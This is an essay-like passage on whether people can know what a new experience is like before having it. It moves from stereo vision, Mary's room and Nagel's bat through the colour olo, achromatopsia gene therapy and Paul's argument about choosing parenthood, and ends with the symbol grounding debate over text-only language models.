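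Other people have reported similar changes. Barry and Bridgeman (2017), in *An Assessment of Stereovision Acquired in Adulthood*, questioned 63 people who had gained stereo vision as adults, 55 of whom had lacked it for as long as they could remember. Many described vivid changes, but they were answering an online questionnaire announced in a vision therapy journal, and anyone who had noticed little difference had less reason to reply. Bruce Bridgeman, who gained stereo vision late himself, also said he now felt he was in the visual world rather than looking at it. He missed one effect of his old vision, which sometimes made a near object seem comically attached to a distant one.

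### Colour as an analogy for depth

In her letter, Barry compared herself to someone who has seen only shades of grey and can suddenly see in full colour. She thought such a person would be overwhelmed by the beauty of the world, and asked whether they could stop looking.

Sacks liked the poetry of this but doubted that it was true. In his 2006 essay "Stereo Sue", he suspected that someone who had grown up without colour would find it confusing, or even impossible, to fit colour into a visual world that was already complete. He thought colour would have no associations or meaning for them.

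He has reason to doubt, because the two cases differ. Barry had always known which things were near and which were far from touch, walking about and perspective. Her new depth perception agreed with this knowledge, so she could use it immediately. A person who gains colour vision can compare it only with what others have told them.

One of Barry's students had an experience closer to what Sacks described. She was born with almost no hearing and at age 12 received a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve. When her doctors first turned it on, she did not recognize sound as sound. It was a frightening, unpleasant feeling, and it came back each time she put on the implant for the first few days. She gradually learned to accept the feeling, then to expect it, and finally to hear some of it as meaningful.

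The analogy does convey how large and welcome the change was for Barry. It carries over a relation, in Gentner's sense, between an old way of seeing and a richer one. A stereoblind reader who sees colour could learn from it that they are probably underestimating what they lack, but not how a snowfall looks with stereo vision to someone standing in it.

### What Mary learns

Mary, the colour scientist in Jackson's 1982 paper "Epiphenomenal Qualia", starts out in much the same position as Barry but knows far more. She lives in a black and white room and studies the world through a black and white television. She learns exactly what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

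Jackson used her to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He restated the argument in 1986, and it comes to this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. On her release, she learns something about them that was true all along, namely what it is like for them to see red.
3. So before her release, she did not know everything about them.
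4. So there are truths about people that are not physical truths, and physicalism is false.

The second premise has to be about other people. Everyone agrees that Mary also learns something about herself, because she is seeing red for the first time, but this does not threaten physicalism. Jackson added that Mary's powers of imagination are irrelevant, because if physicalism were true, she would already know what seeing red is like and would not need to imagine it.

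Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, points out that the black and white room in Mary's story would not keep her from experiencing colour, since she could see colours in dreams or by rubbing her eyes. But if her colour vision deteriorated so much in the room that she lost it, she would not see red when she left. Thompson suggests that Mary should instead be completely colour-blind from birth and have an operation that lets her see colours, which makes her even more like Barry.

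Jackson concluded in the 1980s that Mary learns a new fact. He later accepted physicalism and abandoned the argument, which other philosophers still defend.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains the abilities to recognize, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact. No book could have taught her these abilities, just as no book can teach someone to ride a bicycle, but nobody concludes that cycling involves non-physical facts. Bourget remarks that if Mary lost every memory trace of colour after seeing it, we would not say that she still grasped what colours are like, which gives this view some support. Very precise shades are a difficulty for the view, because people seem to have the knowledge without the abilities. Someone looking at a particular red on a paint chart knows what it is like to see it, but ten minutes later they may be unable to picture it exactly or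 pick it out from its neighbours.

Other physicalists, such as Brian Loar, hold that Mary comes to think of an old fact in a new way. A person can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it, although these are the same fact. Mary similarly knew about the brain state that people are in when they see red, and now she can think of it by being in it herself. Before her release, as Bourget notes, she might have had to think of red as the colour that people call "red". Bourget finds this kind of explanation superficial because it doesn't explain what makes one way of thinking more direct than another, and the usual answers appeal to either consciousness or skill at inference. Jackson's defenders similarly argue that people usually get a new way of thinking about a thing by discovering another of its properties, and they ask which property Mary has discovered.

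Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything from seeing colour. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She recognises the trick at once, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system and can tell which reaction she is having. Dennett thinks this seems absurd only because we imagine Mary knowing a great deal, whereas in the story she knows everything. His version does show that she might be able to name the colour, but she does so after noticing her reaction, so she might not have known what blue is like until then.

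Each of these accounts can explain what happened to Barry.

| What Mary gains | What Barry gained | Why Barry was wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Knowledge of how stereo depth looks | Physiology does not include that fact |
| New abilities | The ability to recognize and imagine stereo depth | She overrated her imagination |
| A new way of thinking of an old fact | A way of thinking of stereo vision through having it | She confused two ways of knowing the same thing |
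| Nothing | Information that a complete science would have given her | Her science was incomplete |

Barry's case cannot decide among them because the first premise of Jackson's argument was never true of her. She knew what Hubel and Wiesel had found about cells that respond to both eyes, which is a tiny part of what happens in a brain. Nobody will ever meet the premise, so no real person can test the argument.

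Barry's mistake is still slightly awkward for Lewis and Nemirow, because she had a false belief as well as lacking an ability. She believed that stereo vision would be much like the depth she already saw, and a belief is false only if some fact contradicts it. They can reply that the fact here is an ordinary one about how much two experiences differ, which she could have learned from someone who had gained stereo vision. This seems right, because anybody can now learn it from her. But it means that some of what Barry lacked was information that words can convey, and she needed to see in stereo only to get the rest.

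Barry's case is also a reason to be careful with Jackson's thought experiment. His readers are confident about what Mary would not know, as Barry was about what she could imagine, but neither had any practice at making such judgements. This may give Dennett some support, though he thinks Jackson's readers underestimate how much scientific knowledge would tell Mary, whereas Barry overestimated how much hers told her.

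### Nagel's bat

Barry had descriptions from other people, whose eyes and brains were much like hers. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel chose an animal that is less like us and cannot describe anything. Most bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. They learn the distance, size and movement of things this way, as we do by sight, but Nagel saw no reason to suppose that perceiving by echo feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

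A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic. Nagel objected that this tells them only what it would be like for a human being to behave like a bat. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought he could not imagine this by any combination of adding to his present experience, subtracting from it and modifying it. These operations are close to Hume's, so Nagel in effect accepted Hume's account of the imagination and concluded that some experiences cannot be imagined.

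Nagel thought we can understand the experiences of people who are similar enough to us. He noted that some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and suggested that someone who knew what that was like might be able to form a rough idea of a bat's much finer sonar. How far analogy can take someone therefore depends on what they have experienced, and an expert echolocator could get further than Nagel could.

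Thompson explains that Jackson held that physicalism is false, while Nagel held only that we do not yet understand how it could be true.

### The missing shade of blue

Hume's own exception to the copy principle seems to be a case of someone reaching a new experience by imagination. He supposed that a man has seen colours of all kinds for thirty years, but never one particular shade of blue. If somebody lays out all the other shades of blue from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a larger step where the shade is missing, and Hume thought the man could imagine it.

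If a and b are the shades on either side of the gap, the man needs the one halfway between them:

missing shade = (a + b) / 2

This may be harder than Hume supposed. Johnson (1984), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, observes that mixed paints sometimes produce a colour one could not have imagined. Johnson, who plays the trombone, also reports that when the next note is a large, unfamiliar jump away, he cannot hear it in his mind until he has played it, though he knows plenty of notes above and below it. But a very small gap, such as the one in Hume's example, is the easiest to fill.

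One way philosophers have tried to reconcile the example with the copy principle is to deny that the shade is a simple idea. Locke had treated different shades of blue as variations on a single idea, and if that is right, a principle about simple ideas does not apply to them. But Hume had already argued against this view. He said that one can pass from a colour to a completely different one by steps too small to notice, so if neighbouring shades were not distinct ideas, the two ends would not be distinct either.

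Another is to explain how the man does it. He notices how much lighter each shade is than the one before, then imagines the shade next to the gap becoming lighter by the same amount. Johnson accepts that this might be how it works, but points out that the exception remains, because the man still has a simple idea that he did not copy from an impression.

Phillip Cummins suggested that having an idea of the shade is just being able to recognize it, which someone who knows all the neighbouring shades could plausibly do. Lewis said something similar about Mary. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, objects that this makes the example ordinary, whereas Hume called it contradictory. Nelson thinks Hume included it on purpose, to show that the copy principle is a generalisation from experience. If the principle were true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", nobody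 could conceive of an exception. On Nelson's reading, Hume claimed only that the exception is conceivable, not that anyone has ever had such an idea. But Hume asked his readers whether the man could form the idea and expected most to say yes, which sounds like a prediction about real people.

The most promising defence is to limit the exception. The man can fill the gap only because he has impressions of the shades around it, so the idea still depends on experience, though it isn't a copy. The principle would then be that every simple idea derives from an impression of the same thing or from impressions of closely similar things.

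Johnson doubts that Hume can draw the line there. Any simple idea seems to belong to some series, and a person who can fill a gap in a series can perhaps also continue it past the end. They might then imagine sounds that only bats can hear or colours that only other animals can see. It would then be pointless to ask, as Hume liked to do, which impression a suspicious philosophical idea came from.

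But pitches and hues are arranged differently. A sound too high for human ears would continue the series of pitches we know, so a listener has some idea of its direction. Thompson describes hues as a circle in which the two ends of the rainbow join through the purples. Someone who continues past violet, hoping to reach the ultraviolet colours that a bee might see, therefore arrives at purple and then red.

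### A new dimension

Thompson separates two ways in which one person's colour vision can exceed another's. The first is sensitivity, the ability to tell more shades apart within the same range. The man who lacks one shade of blue needs only greater sensitivity. The second is dimensionality, the number of lights a person must adjust to match any test light. Most people need three, so three numbers can describe any colour they see. People with the most common severe forms of colour blindness need only two, and they see yellows and blues but no reds or greens.

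Suppose we describe every colour that such a person knows by three numbers, the last of which is always zero. The colour halfway between (2, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) is (4, 6, 0). Averaging, exaggerating or reducing these colours always leaves the last number at zero, because these operations cannot create a difference that none of the starting colours have. A person can therefore fill in a missing shade within the dimensions they already have, but cannot add a new dimension this way.

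Jackson's 1982 paper also had an example of this, which has received much less attention than Mary. Fred consistently sorts ripe tomatoes that look identical to everyone else into two groups, and he calls their colours red₁ and red₂. We are to Fred as a red-green colour-blind person is to us. Thompson points out that red₂, despite its name, has to be a whole new family of colours rather than a missing shade of red. That new family might have a missing shade of its own.

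Fred's extra quality may not count as a colour. We might instead call it a shimmer or a kind of lustre that only he can see. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we have no commonly accepted test for whether something is a colour, unless it is one of our colours.

### Olo

In 2025, five people saw a colour that no natural light can produce. Colour vision depends on three types of cone cell in the retina, which respond most to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. The range of the M cones overlaps with those of the other two, so any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones nearby. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this by aiming a laser at individual cones.

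They first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each person's retina and identified their types. Then they tracked the eye's movements and delivered 100,000 tiny pulses of light a second, aimed only at the M cones. The person saw a small coloured square, not quite twice as wide as the full moon, a little to the side of where they were looking. Fong and colleagues named its colour "olo", after the ideal pattern of 0, 1, 0 for the three types of cone. They did not quite reach it, since by their estimate only a third of the light the cones captured went to the intended cell.

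To find out whether olo really lay outside the normal range, they asked people to match it with light from an adjustable laser, which produces the purest natural colours. Everyone had to dilute olo with white first:

olo + white = purest natural teal

Adding white makes a colour paler, so if olo matches the purest natural teal only after white is added, undiluted olo must be purer than any natural teal. When the researchers aimed the pulses two cells away from their targets, people saw only the ordinary colour of the laser.

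People called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation, or vividness, 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearest laser colours. Three of the five were co-authors of the paper and knew its purpose, but not which condition they were seeing. Wishful thinking could have influenced their ratings, but it would hardly explain why all five had to add white.

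Olo is new in a different way from Fred's red₂. It has a place among familiar colours, beyond teal, and the viewers described it as one would expect, by combining blue with green and then increasing the vividness. Someone who has never seen it can follow the same directions, as Hume's man does, but with familiar colours on only one side of the new one. We don't know whether they would imagine it correctly, because nobody asked the five viewers to imagine olo before they saw it. Barry's example is a reason for caution, because she too thought she only had to increase something she already had.

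Fong and colleagues hope to use the method to add a dimension to people's colour vision. They could send signals to the brain as if some cones contained a different pigment, and test whether a red-green colour-blind person comes to see the full range of colours, or whether a person with normal vision comes to see a fourth dimension of colour. The second result would be closest to Fred's case.

### Seeing red for the first time

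People with achromatopsia, an inherited condition in which none of the cones work, most closely resemble Mary as Thompson redescribes her. They rely on their rods, the cells that other people use in dim light, and see in blurry shades of grey. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied four patients who had received a working copy of the faulty gene in one eye.

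Red things on dark backgrounds looked different to the patients, though they did not report a dramatic change and the standard clinical tests found no colour vision. DeMarco, in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, reports that one patient sent Ayelet McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers and wrote, "Wow, this looks glowing. Can you tell me what color it is?" Another said that red seemed to be on a different level from the screen, "like a different dimension".

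McKyton and colleagues designed tests to explain these descriptions. In one, the patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of varying lightness, so that they could not find it by lightness alone. They could see a red stripe with the treated eye but not with the untreated one. Two patients could detect only red, one could detect red and yellow, and one could detect red, yellow and cyan. In another test, they looked for a red circle among grey ones. Most people spot the red one at once however many grey ones there are, but the patients searched slowly and took longer as the number of circles grew.

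An article from CFHU, the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, quotes the researchers' remark that the patients had no appropriate words for what they saw. When pressed, the patients said that it "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background". These are comparisons with brightness and depth, which they already knew. Barry had done the reverse and compared depth with colour. In both cases, people used a familiar kind of difference between things to describe a new one, and a listener who had only the comparison would misunderstand it. Someone who took the patients literally, for example, would expect red to be a kind of light or a kind of distance.

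The viewers of olo had no such difficulty, because they had names for the colours next to it. The patients also use almost the same words as Thompson, who wondered whether Fred's extra quality might be a shimmer or a lustre. McKyton told DeMarco that the patients see red differently from grey, but that nobody yet knows whether they can tell one colour from another. If they can't, there is little reason to call what they see a hue.

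The results fit Sacks's doubt better than Barry's prediction, since all the patients seem to have been able to stop looking. But the test is not fair, because the treatment gave them so little colour. ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* mentions that signals from the rods may have drowned out those from the treated cones. Rods hardly respond to red light, which could be why red was the colour the patients detected.

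The brain may also have to learn to use cones while it is young. Of the four patients, the seven-year-old child improved more than the three adults, and only the child saw red as lighter than before. In 2022, *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* had reported new signals from the cones in the visual cortex of two out of four treated children aged 10 to 15. Results vary widely between patients. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a 2024 review, describes a trial that treated a different faulty gene, in which colour vision responded in 6 of 23 people. McKyton would like to scan patients' brains while they see the glow, to see whether it activates the areas that other people use for colour. Such a scan could show that the patients process red much as other people do, but not whether red looks the same to them.

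## Becoming a parent: predicting an experience before having it

Someone expecting a first child has usually been exhausted before, has loved people, and has lain awake worrying about them. Unlike the patients who saw red for the first time, they don't need a new sense to have the experience ahead of them. But they have never felt all this about a child of their own, and the combination may have features that none of its parts has, just as a pet fish usually lives in a tank though most pets and most fish don't.

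The American philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that people cannot know in advance what having a child will be like, and that this undermines the usual way of deciding whether to have one. She developed the idea in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Trying Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is epistemically transformative for someone who has never tasted anything like it, but it is rarely personally transformative. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both.

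### Paul's argument

Guides for prospective parents often tell people to imagine themselves in five or ten years' time and ask whether a baby would make them happier. Paul's argument against choosing this way has four premises:

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person must give each outcome at least a rough value.
2. When people choose as the guides suggest, the value of having a child depends mainly on what it would be like for them.
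3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.
4. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally give it even a rough value of this kind.

It follows that nobody can rationally choose to have a child, or to stay childless, because of what they think having one would be like, since both choices depend on the same comparison. Paul is not saying that people should or shouldn't have children. They could still choose rationally on other grounds, as farmers once did when they needed more workers. She also accepts that if people who can't have children are deeply sad because they think having one would have given them the best life, their sadness is not rational, though she adds that it isn't wrong or blameworthy.

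Paul supports the third premise by comparing prospective parents to Mary before she leaves her black-and-white room. Babysitting can teach a person how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but not what it is like to carry, give birth to and raise their own child. Paul also points out that both mothers and fathers go through large hormonal changes, which babysitting does not cause. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a new cause can produce a familiar feeling. The hormonal changes would make the experience new in kind only if they made parents feel something unlike anything they had felt before.

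For the fourth premise, she compares the prospective parent to someone who has to value a lottery ticket without knowing the prize. That person might guess the right figure, but would have no good reason to choose it.

### Where the unknown value enters

Decision theory tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

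Suppose a couple think there is a 70% chance that having a child would go well for them, which they value at 60, and a 30% chance that it would go badly, which they value at −40. They value staying childless at 20.

expected value of having a child = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−40) = 30

Since 30 is more than 20, they should have a child. But if a good outcome is worth only 40 to them, the total falls to 16, and they should stay childless. Paul's objection would apply even if they had the probabilities right. They have no basis for choosing 60 rather than 40, because both figures depend on what it is like to be a parent.

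Decision theorists have rules for people who do not know the probabilities. A cautious person can compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Here that means staying childless, since 20 is better than −40. An optimist can compare the best outcomes and have the child, since 60 is better than 20. Paul replies that both rules still require knowing the value of each outcome. In the case of Vegemite, calling the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" does not help, because a person who has never tasted it does not know how delicious or how disgusting it would be.

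The couple could also treat the value itself as uncertain. If they think parenthood is equally likely to be worth 80, 30 or −20 to them, they can use the average, which is 30. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences, so the decision to become a parent poses no special difficulty for decision theory. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Paul denies that prospective parents can reasonably narrow down the range of values or say how likely each one is.

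This is hard to believe about new experiences in general. People who have never had a kidney stone can rationally expect to hate having one, because nearly everyone who has had one did. Someone who has broken a leg can even learn roughly how bad a kidney stone is by asking a person who has had both which was worse. Vegemite is harder to predict because some people love it and others can't stand it. If nearly everyone who tried it loved it, a newcomer could expect to enjoy it without having any idea of the taste.

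### Imagining a new kind of love

In *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), the American philosopher Amy Kind rejects the third premise. She argues that people can sometimes work out what a new experience is like by adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences they have had, which she calls imaginative scaffolding. For example, a hiker who knows other desert trails, and has at least seen pictures of an oasis, can work out what it would be like to hike to one. Nagel thought such additions, subtractions and modifications were inadequate for imagining a bat's experience, but Kind thinks people who are good at imagining can get further with them than most of us suppose.

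She also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around experiences that are new in kind. Paul doesn't count eating another strawberry as a new kind of experience, even though each strawberry tastes slightly different. Climbers often say that climbing Mount Everest changed their lives. But someone who has already climbed Kilimanjaro, used an ice axe and pushed themselves to their limit has had every kind of experience that Everest involves, unless climbing Everest counts as its own kind of experience.

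Kind applies this to parental love, which Paul treats as a large part of what is new about becoming a parent. Before they have children, people may have loved their parents, friends, a partner or a dog. These loves differ, but Kind sees no reason to think that someone who knows several of them could never imagine another. Many would get it wrong, but she thinks this may only show that they are bad at imagining. She argues that imagining is a skill, and that most prospective parents hardly practise it. Kind admits that she made little effort to imagine parental love before she had children. At her talks on the subject, a few audience members have said they seriously tried, and all of them reported getting it more or less right.

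These reports are weak evidence because the people were remembering what they had once imagined, and by then they knew what parental love was like. Kind's examples of skilled imaginers do not help much either. The animal scientist Temple Grandin tests cattle-handling equipment in her mind before anyone builds it, and her designs worked even though animal handlers doubted they would. But she was predicting what cattle and machinery would do, and she could check her predictions and improve. Kind's son practised a trick serve in table tennis hundreds of times, and each time he could see where the ball went. Someone who practises imagining parental love gets no such correction until the child arrives. They might succeed, but until then they can't tell whether they have, just as Barry couldn't tell whether she was right when she thought she could imagine stereo vision.

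Paul argued that comparisons help only if a person has experienced something that closely resembles the new thing. Being told that Vegemite tastes somewhat like Marmite is useless to someone who has tasted neither. By this standard, a person who has eaten Marmite can learn something from the comparison, so the disagreement is about whether any other love is close enough to parental love. Kind grants that seeing colour for the first time may be beyond anyone's imagination, but replies that few of our big decisions are like that.

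### Knowing in part

Cath (2018) begins *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* with the puzzle that people write and read books about what an experience is like, even though philosophers often say that nobody can learn this from other people's accounts. In *What It Is Like to Go to War*, for example, the veteran Karl Marlantes tries to explain war to young people who may have to fight and to the politicians who may send them.

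Yuri Cath, a philosopher in Australia, resolves the puzzle by distinguishing three standards of knowledge, which are different ways of knowing truths about how an experience feels. Someone who has been to war knows these truths through that experience, which is the gold standard. An ambulance officer who has never been to war can reach the silver standard. By talking to veterans, she learns which of their feelings resemble those she has had when treating badly injured and sometimes violent people, and she uses her own feelings as a sample of theirs. A reader who learns the same facts but has no similar experience to connect them with reaches the bronze standard.

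Silver-standard knowledge can be better or worse, depending on how many features the two experiences share and how similar they are. Ordinary language allows for this, since we can say one person knows what war is like better than another, or knows it in part. In *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), Cath returns to the tension between the idea that knowing what an experience is like requires having had it and the idea that it requires only knowing the answer to a question.

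Cath uses the three standards to argue that Paul's third and fourth premises are both plausible only if "know" changes its meaning between them. On the gold standard, the third premise is trivially true, since only parents know parenthood through having been parents, but the fourth is doubtful, because a person might give parenthood a rough value without that kind of knowledge. On the silver standard, the fourth premise is plausible but the third is false, because someone who has raised a younger brother and talked to many parents already knows a good deal about what it is like to have a child.

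Whether this is enough to estimate the value roughly depends on how much of the value comes from the parts that resemble nothing else. Paul thinks that what it is like to have a child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else in the decision. If that is because of a feeling only parents have, a prospective parent who knew all about the tiredness and the worry still could not estimate the total. The familiar parts may also change in value when combined. Being woken at night by a car alarm is just annoying, but being woken by one's own baby may be annoying, frightening and tender at once. A prospective parent cannot find the value of the whole by adding up what each part was worth to them before.

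### Asking a stranger

Both replies try to show that people can know something of what parenthood is like before choosing it. But it may be possible to predict how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. Paul allows this in principle. She writes that if a perfect duplicate of you had a child and described the experience, you would probably still not know what it was like, but that if the duplicate told you what values to assign, you could use them in an ordinary calculation. She dismisses this case as science fiction, but it is still an exception to the fourth premise. In practice, the question is how similar to you another person must be for their report to help.

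A study that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2009 suggests that a stranger may be similar enough to us for their experience to help predict ours. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) describes the first experiment, in which 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it on a scale from 1 to 100. Some saw a photograph and a profile of the man, with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only the score that another woman had given after her own date with him. The women who saw the score made errors 49% smaller than the others did.

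According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the researchers gave each woman the other kind of information after she had made her prediction, so all the women went into their dates knowing the same things. The difference therefore lay in the predictions, not in the dates. The men had probably not exaggerated in their profiles, because women who relied on the profiles enjoyed their dates more than they had predicted.

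In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and learned that another student would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being assigned each one. The other half saw only how one other student had felt after being assigned the worst type, whose members supposedly "seek contentment rather than challenge". The researchers then assigned everyone that type. The students who knew only about another person's reaction had made 63% smaller errors in predicting their own feelings.

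Few people believed this method worked. After their dates, 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction, and 84% said they would learn more about a future date from a profile.

The first experiment is more relevant to Paul because a single number does not describe what a date is like. A woman who saw that another woman had given the man a score of 80 did not know whether he was funny or a good listener. She could still predict her own enjoyment better than a woman who had his photograph and could try to imagine the conversation. This kind of inferential understanding did not depend on knowing what the experience would be like.

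But a speed date is a familiar event, so the experiment does not show how well a stranger's score would predict a completely new experience. The women were also all students at the same university, and each got her score from someone who had met the same man. A prospective parent cannot ask anyone who has already raised their child. Gilbert noticed a similar problem with marriage, telling Time that the only person who could really help would be someone who had been married to the same partner. Even then, he said, his first wife could not have predicted very well what his second wife would experience. He added with a laugh that he was probably falling for the biases he studied.

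The report also has to be recent. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) suggests that anyone considering a cruise should ask someone who has just returned from one. National Geographic notes that people are bad at remembering how past experiences felt. A grandmother's account of her children's first year may therefore be less useful than one from a neighbour who has a baby now, though the neighbour can't yet describe having a teenager.

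### Choosing by the statistics

A couple could allow for the differences between children by asking thousands of parents instead of one. Paul considers this option and divides people into four groups: parents who are better or worse off than if they had stayed childless, and childless people who are better or worse off than if they had become parents. If most parents are better off, it might seem rational to have a child without trying to imagine what it would be like.

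Paul thinks the evidence, if anything, points the other way. A 2008 survey analysis she cites found that no group of parents, whatever their income, sex, education or marital status, reported higher emotional well-being than people without children. Other results were mixed. For example, in a 2013 study, fathers were more satisfied with their lives than childless men, but mothers were not more satisfied than childless women.

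However, averages like these do not show how large Paul's groups are. If seven out of ten parents gain 10 points of well-being from having children and three lose 30, the average parent loses 2 points, although most parents are better off. The averages also compare different people, and childless people may have been happier or less happy to begin with. Paul's groups depend on how well the same person would have done after the opposite choice, which nobody can observe.

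Paul's main objection would apply even if the statistics were perfect. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because parents score lower on average. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother but has a child because parents in her world score higher on average. Paul finds both choices bizarre. She concludes that prospective parents face a dilemma, because they can choose rationally only by ignoring how they feel about having children.

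The dilemma seems overstated, because Sally's feelings are evidence about Sally. If people who long for children tend to be happier as parents than people who dread having them, she should use the figures for people like her, and her longing would count in favour of having a child. Paul replies that the research was not detailed enough to support such individual predictions, and that people who trust their own judgement about which group they will end up in claim an ability they don't have. This was a reasonable criticism of the evidence available at the time, but better studies could overturn it without teaching anyone what it is like to be a parent. Paul suspects that such studies would help only up to a point, because people would still need a kind of self-knowledge that they can't have before becoming parents.

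### Are new experiences harder to predict?

If Paul is right, people should be worse at predicting how they will feel after a transformative experience than after an ordinary one. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this using other researchers' existing studies. In a typical study, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, and others report how happy they are once it has happened. Mathony and Messerli sorted the studies by whether the event was transformative, like a serious illness, or ordinary, like a football game. The prediction error is the gap between predicted and reported happiness, in standard deviations.

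| Type of experience | Studies | Participants | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 4 | 926 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary | 44 | 4,104 | 0.70 |

The errors were fairly large and almost exactly the same size. Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken, provided that these studies measure the ability she had in mind. The result does challenge her argument. Most people think it reasonable to buy a football ticket because they expect to enjoy the game. If they predict their happiness after a serious illness no less accurately, it is unclear why only the second kind of prediction should be irrational.

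But four studies are very few. Mathony and Messerli seem to treat the 926 participants as independent evidence in their statistical test, although people in the same study were all predicting much the same event, so the match is less certain than it appears. They also acknowledge a dispute about whether such studies exaggerate people's errors, because participants may predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general. This could hide a real difference if it affected the four studies more or less than the other 44. The studies also don't show how people made their predictions. Someone who expects to be unhappy after a diagnosis may be imagining the experience, or may simply know that ill people are often unhappy.

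The most direct way to test predictions about parenthood is to ask the same people what they expect before the birth and how they feel a year or two after it. This would still leave out people who decided against having children, some of whom may have been right about how they would have felt.

An accurate prediction might still not settle the choice, because having a child can change what a person values. Suppose a woman who loves travel and quiet rates the life of a parent at −20 now but would rate it at 50 once she had a child. A friend who had gone through the same change could tell her this, and she could believe it. She would then know how she would feel, but not whether to choose by her current preferences or the ones she would acquire.

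According to Mathony and Messerli, Paul proposes that people should ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become, rather than try to predict whether they would enjoy it. They can answer this question in advance, just as someone can want to try durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, out of curiosity about the taste. But curiosity is a weaker reason for having a child than for trying a fruit, because having a child is much harder to undo.

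## Language models that have read about the world but not seen it

Prospective parents have had related experiences to draw on, but a language model trained only on text has had none of the experiences it can describe. Such a model is a program that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of writing. By Hume's standards it has no ideas, because it has no impressions to copy. People born blind can make up for some of what they miss through touch and hearing, but anything a text-only model understands must come from words. Philosophers therefore use these models to test whether understanding needs experience.

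### The argument from grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out what he called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. The symbols in a computer seem to be in the same position, with no meaning except the one people give them.

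Harnad's solution resembles Locke's. A few elementary words have to be connected to perception, through the ability to pick out the things they name. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes him as saying that the rest of a language can then come from "symbol composition alone". One of his examples was learning the word "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

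M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions speakers can use them to convey, such as getting somebody to open a window. Understanding an expression, in their account, is working out the intention behind it. They argued that a model trained on text cannot learn this relation, however much text it reads, because it receives only the expressions.

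They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar conversations. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

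This has turned out to be wrong as a prediction about what a model could say. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Within a few years, text-only models could give sensible advice about bears and explain how to build a catapult. These models had read survival guides and physics textbooks, whereas the octopus had only listened to two people chatting. Bender and Koller argued that the quantity of text didn't matter, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But Evans's toy language shows that a learner who has worked out how words combine doesn't have to memorise replies.

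Bender and Koller also said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This is true, but a person can know a great deal about a thing without being able to recognize it. If the definition of meaning includes a link between words and objects, a text-only model does not know what its words mean, however well it reasons with them, and its performance could hardly count against the argument. Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without being shown which sentences correspond. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

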